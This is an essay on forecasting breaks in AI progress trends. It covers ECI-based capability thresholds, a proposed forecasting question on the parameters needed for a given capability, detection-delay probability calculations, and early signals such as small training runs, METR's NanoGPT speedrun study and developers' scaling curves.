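A forecast of a trend break needs a rule that fixes the metric, baseline, threshold and data source before the new models arrive. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule for capability. A company crosses the threshold if its ECI scores rise at least five times as fast as the baseline over at least three months. The baseline covers a fixed period, because one that kept adding new models would steepen as progress sped up and might never reveal a break.

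They derive the factor of five from OpenAI's published safety framework and show that it is compatible with Anthropic's threshold of a doubling sustained for a year. Both add a year of extra progress, since (5 − 1) × 3 months and (2 − 1) × 12 months each equal 12 months.

As a test, they compared Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days earlier. The score rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times their baseline of 16.4, which is well below the threshold. Anyone can repeat this calculation, but the rule would miss a permanent doubling in the rate of progress. It also relies on two scores. If each had a standard error of 2 points, the slope between them would have a standard error of nearly 8 points a year.

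Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date models by when they became available internally, since a company could delay a release to stay under the threshold. Internal dates are often secret, so a public question usually has to use release dates.

The following question applies the same principles to capability per parameter.

> Will the number of parameters an open-weight model needs for an ECI of 120 fall faster in 2027 and 2028 than its 2024–2026 trend? The metric is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest total parameter count, including all experts, among open-weight language models with an ECI of at least 120. A record is a model that lowers this figure when it is released. The baseline is an unweighted least-squares line through all records from 1 July 2024 to 31 December 2026. The answer is yes if at least two records from different developers, both released in 2027 or 2028, fall below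 the baseline's one-sided 95% prediction limit, and no otherwise. Parameter counts come from the developers' model cards. Scores and release dates for all models come from Epoch AI's public ECI data as of 31 March 2029. The question is void if Epoch AI has stopped publishing the index by that date or if the baseline has fewer than six records.

An ECI of 120 lies between the scores of Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.1-405B, so small models can plausibly reach it. The question uses open models because their sizes are public, and requires two developers so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual model. All scores come from the same version of the index because Epoch AI's updates can shift old scores. A positive result would not identify the cause, since longer training or distillation could also produce it.

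The two-year window is based on how long a divergence would probably take to become evident. Suppose the baseline has eight records spread evenly over 30 months, with a scatter of 0.5 doublings, and the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves every six months. If progress became twice as fast at the start of 2027, a typical new record would cross the prediction limit after about 8 months. If it became 1.5 times as fast, that would take about 19 months, leaving little time in the window for a second developer to follow.

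### From a waiting time to a date

To put a probability on a date, a forecaster needs the release lag, the detection delay and a prior for when a break begins. The metrics that Epoch AI examined in April 2026 go back to March 2022 and contain one clear break, the arrival of reasoning models. That suggests a rate of about 0.25 breaks a year. This estimate is weak because it rests on a single event, which was a break in capability but may not have been a break in efficiency. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up research soon should choose a higher rate.

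Suppose also that six months pass between a discovery and the first public model that uses it, and that the detection delay is equally likely to be 8 or 19 months. The chance that a break has become evident H years after the start of 2027 is then the average, over the two delays d, of

1 − e^(−0.25(H − 0.5 − d))

with d in years and each term counted as zero until H exceeds 0.5 + d.

| By the end of | A new break has begun | It is evident |
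|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 39% | 9% |
| 2029 | 53% | 29% |
| 2030 | 63% | 44% |

The last column is probably too high for the later years, because the prediction limit widens as the baseline extends further. The column also leaves out the wait for a second developer.

If the question has a 5% chance of a false yes, its total chance of a yes by the end of 2028 is about 14%, and about a third of that comes from false alarms. A no would also be weak evidence, since it would only lower the chance that a break had begun from 39% to about 33%. A break that began before 2027 would be harder to detect, because its first models would be part of the baseline and make it steeper.

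Forecasts like this are best stated as probabilities for given dates, because an average date can be meaningless. Li and colleagues show that if a forecaster is unsure whether AI's contribution to research is strong enough to produce runaway growth, the average wait for it can be infinite even when it is certain to come. For one illustrative prior, the median wait was 17 months.

### Signals that could come earlier

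Small training runs avoid much of the delay. Each month, a laboratory can train a small model with the best current method, keeping the data and target loss fixed, and record the compute needed. If repeated runs reduced the scatter to 0.1 doublings, a speed-up to 1.5 times the threefold pace would be detectable in about three and a half months, compared with 2.8 years for released models. But small runs miss gains that appear only at large scale, and outsiders can test only published methods.

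The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, comes close to such an experiment. METR notes that the average speed-up per contribution has stayed steady since January 2025. METR also used the contest to measure how well AI agents do this kind of research. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. It then ran agents on the problem to find the budget above which humans would have achieved more for the same money. That budget was between zero and $3,000, although METR spent more than $10,000 on the runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made modest gains. By this measure, agents working alone were not yet transforming research in mid-2026, though they might have been helping human researchers a good deal. Developers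 may also have trained their models on this contest, which would make the agents look better than they are.

*TasteVal* (2026) measures a different skill, experimental research taste, as a compute multiplier. Among frontier models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). The break also appears when the multiplier is plotted against the ECI instead of the date, so progress in this skill has sped up relative to general capability. However, the measure has not yet been shown to give early warning. METR dates the faster progress at Anthropic from October 2025, two months before this break, and *TasteVal* came out a year later.

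Surveys of developers' staff are quick but unreliable. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Developers' own scaling curves should give the earliest warning. Before committing to a large run, a developer can train a series of small models with the new recipe and compare the fitted curve with the old recipe's. A change in slope would suggest a gain that grows with scale, months before any outsider could test the finished model. Such curves can mislead, however. OpenAI's loss figures showed a sharp break in early 2026 that did not appear in the capability indices. Developers also keep most of their curves secret. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic monitors its own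 progress for signs of acceleration but does not publish the evidence.

Li and colleagues' model shows how much this access could matter. In the model, an observer sees every research improvement as it happens and has to decide whether they are arriving at a steady or an increasing rate. The number of improvements needed follows nearly the same law as the waiting time, with an exponent of two thirds on the size of the signal. If each improvement raises capability by 1%, their approximation gives about 130 improvements for a 5% error rate, with some 60% of the expected time to runaway growth still left. If each improvement doubles capability, about eight are enough, but after nine only 9% of the time remains. Developers who record every small gain are closer to the first case, while outsiders who rely on public releases are closer to the second, because those releases are few and large.
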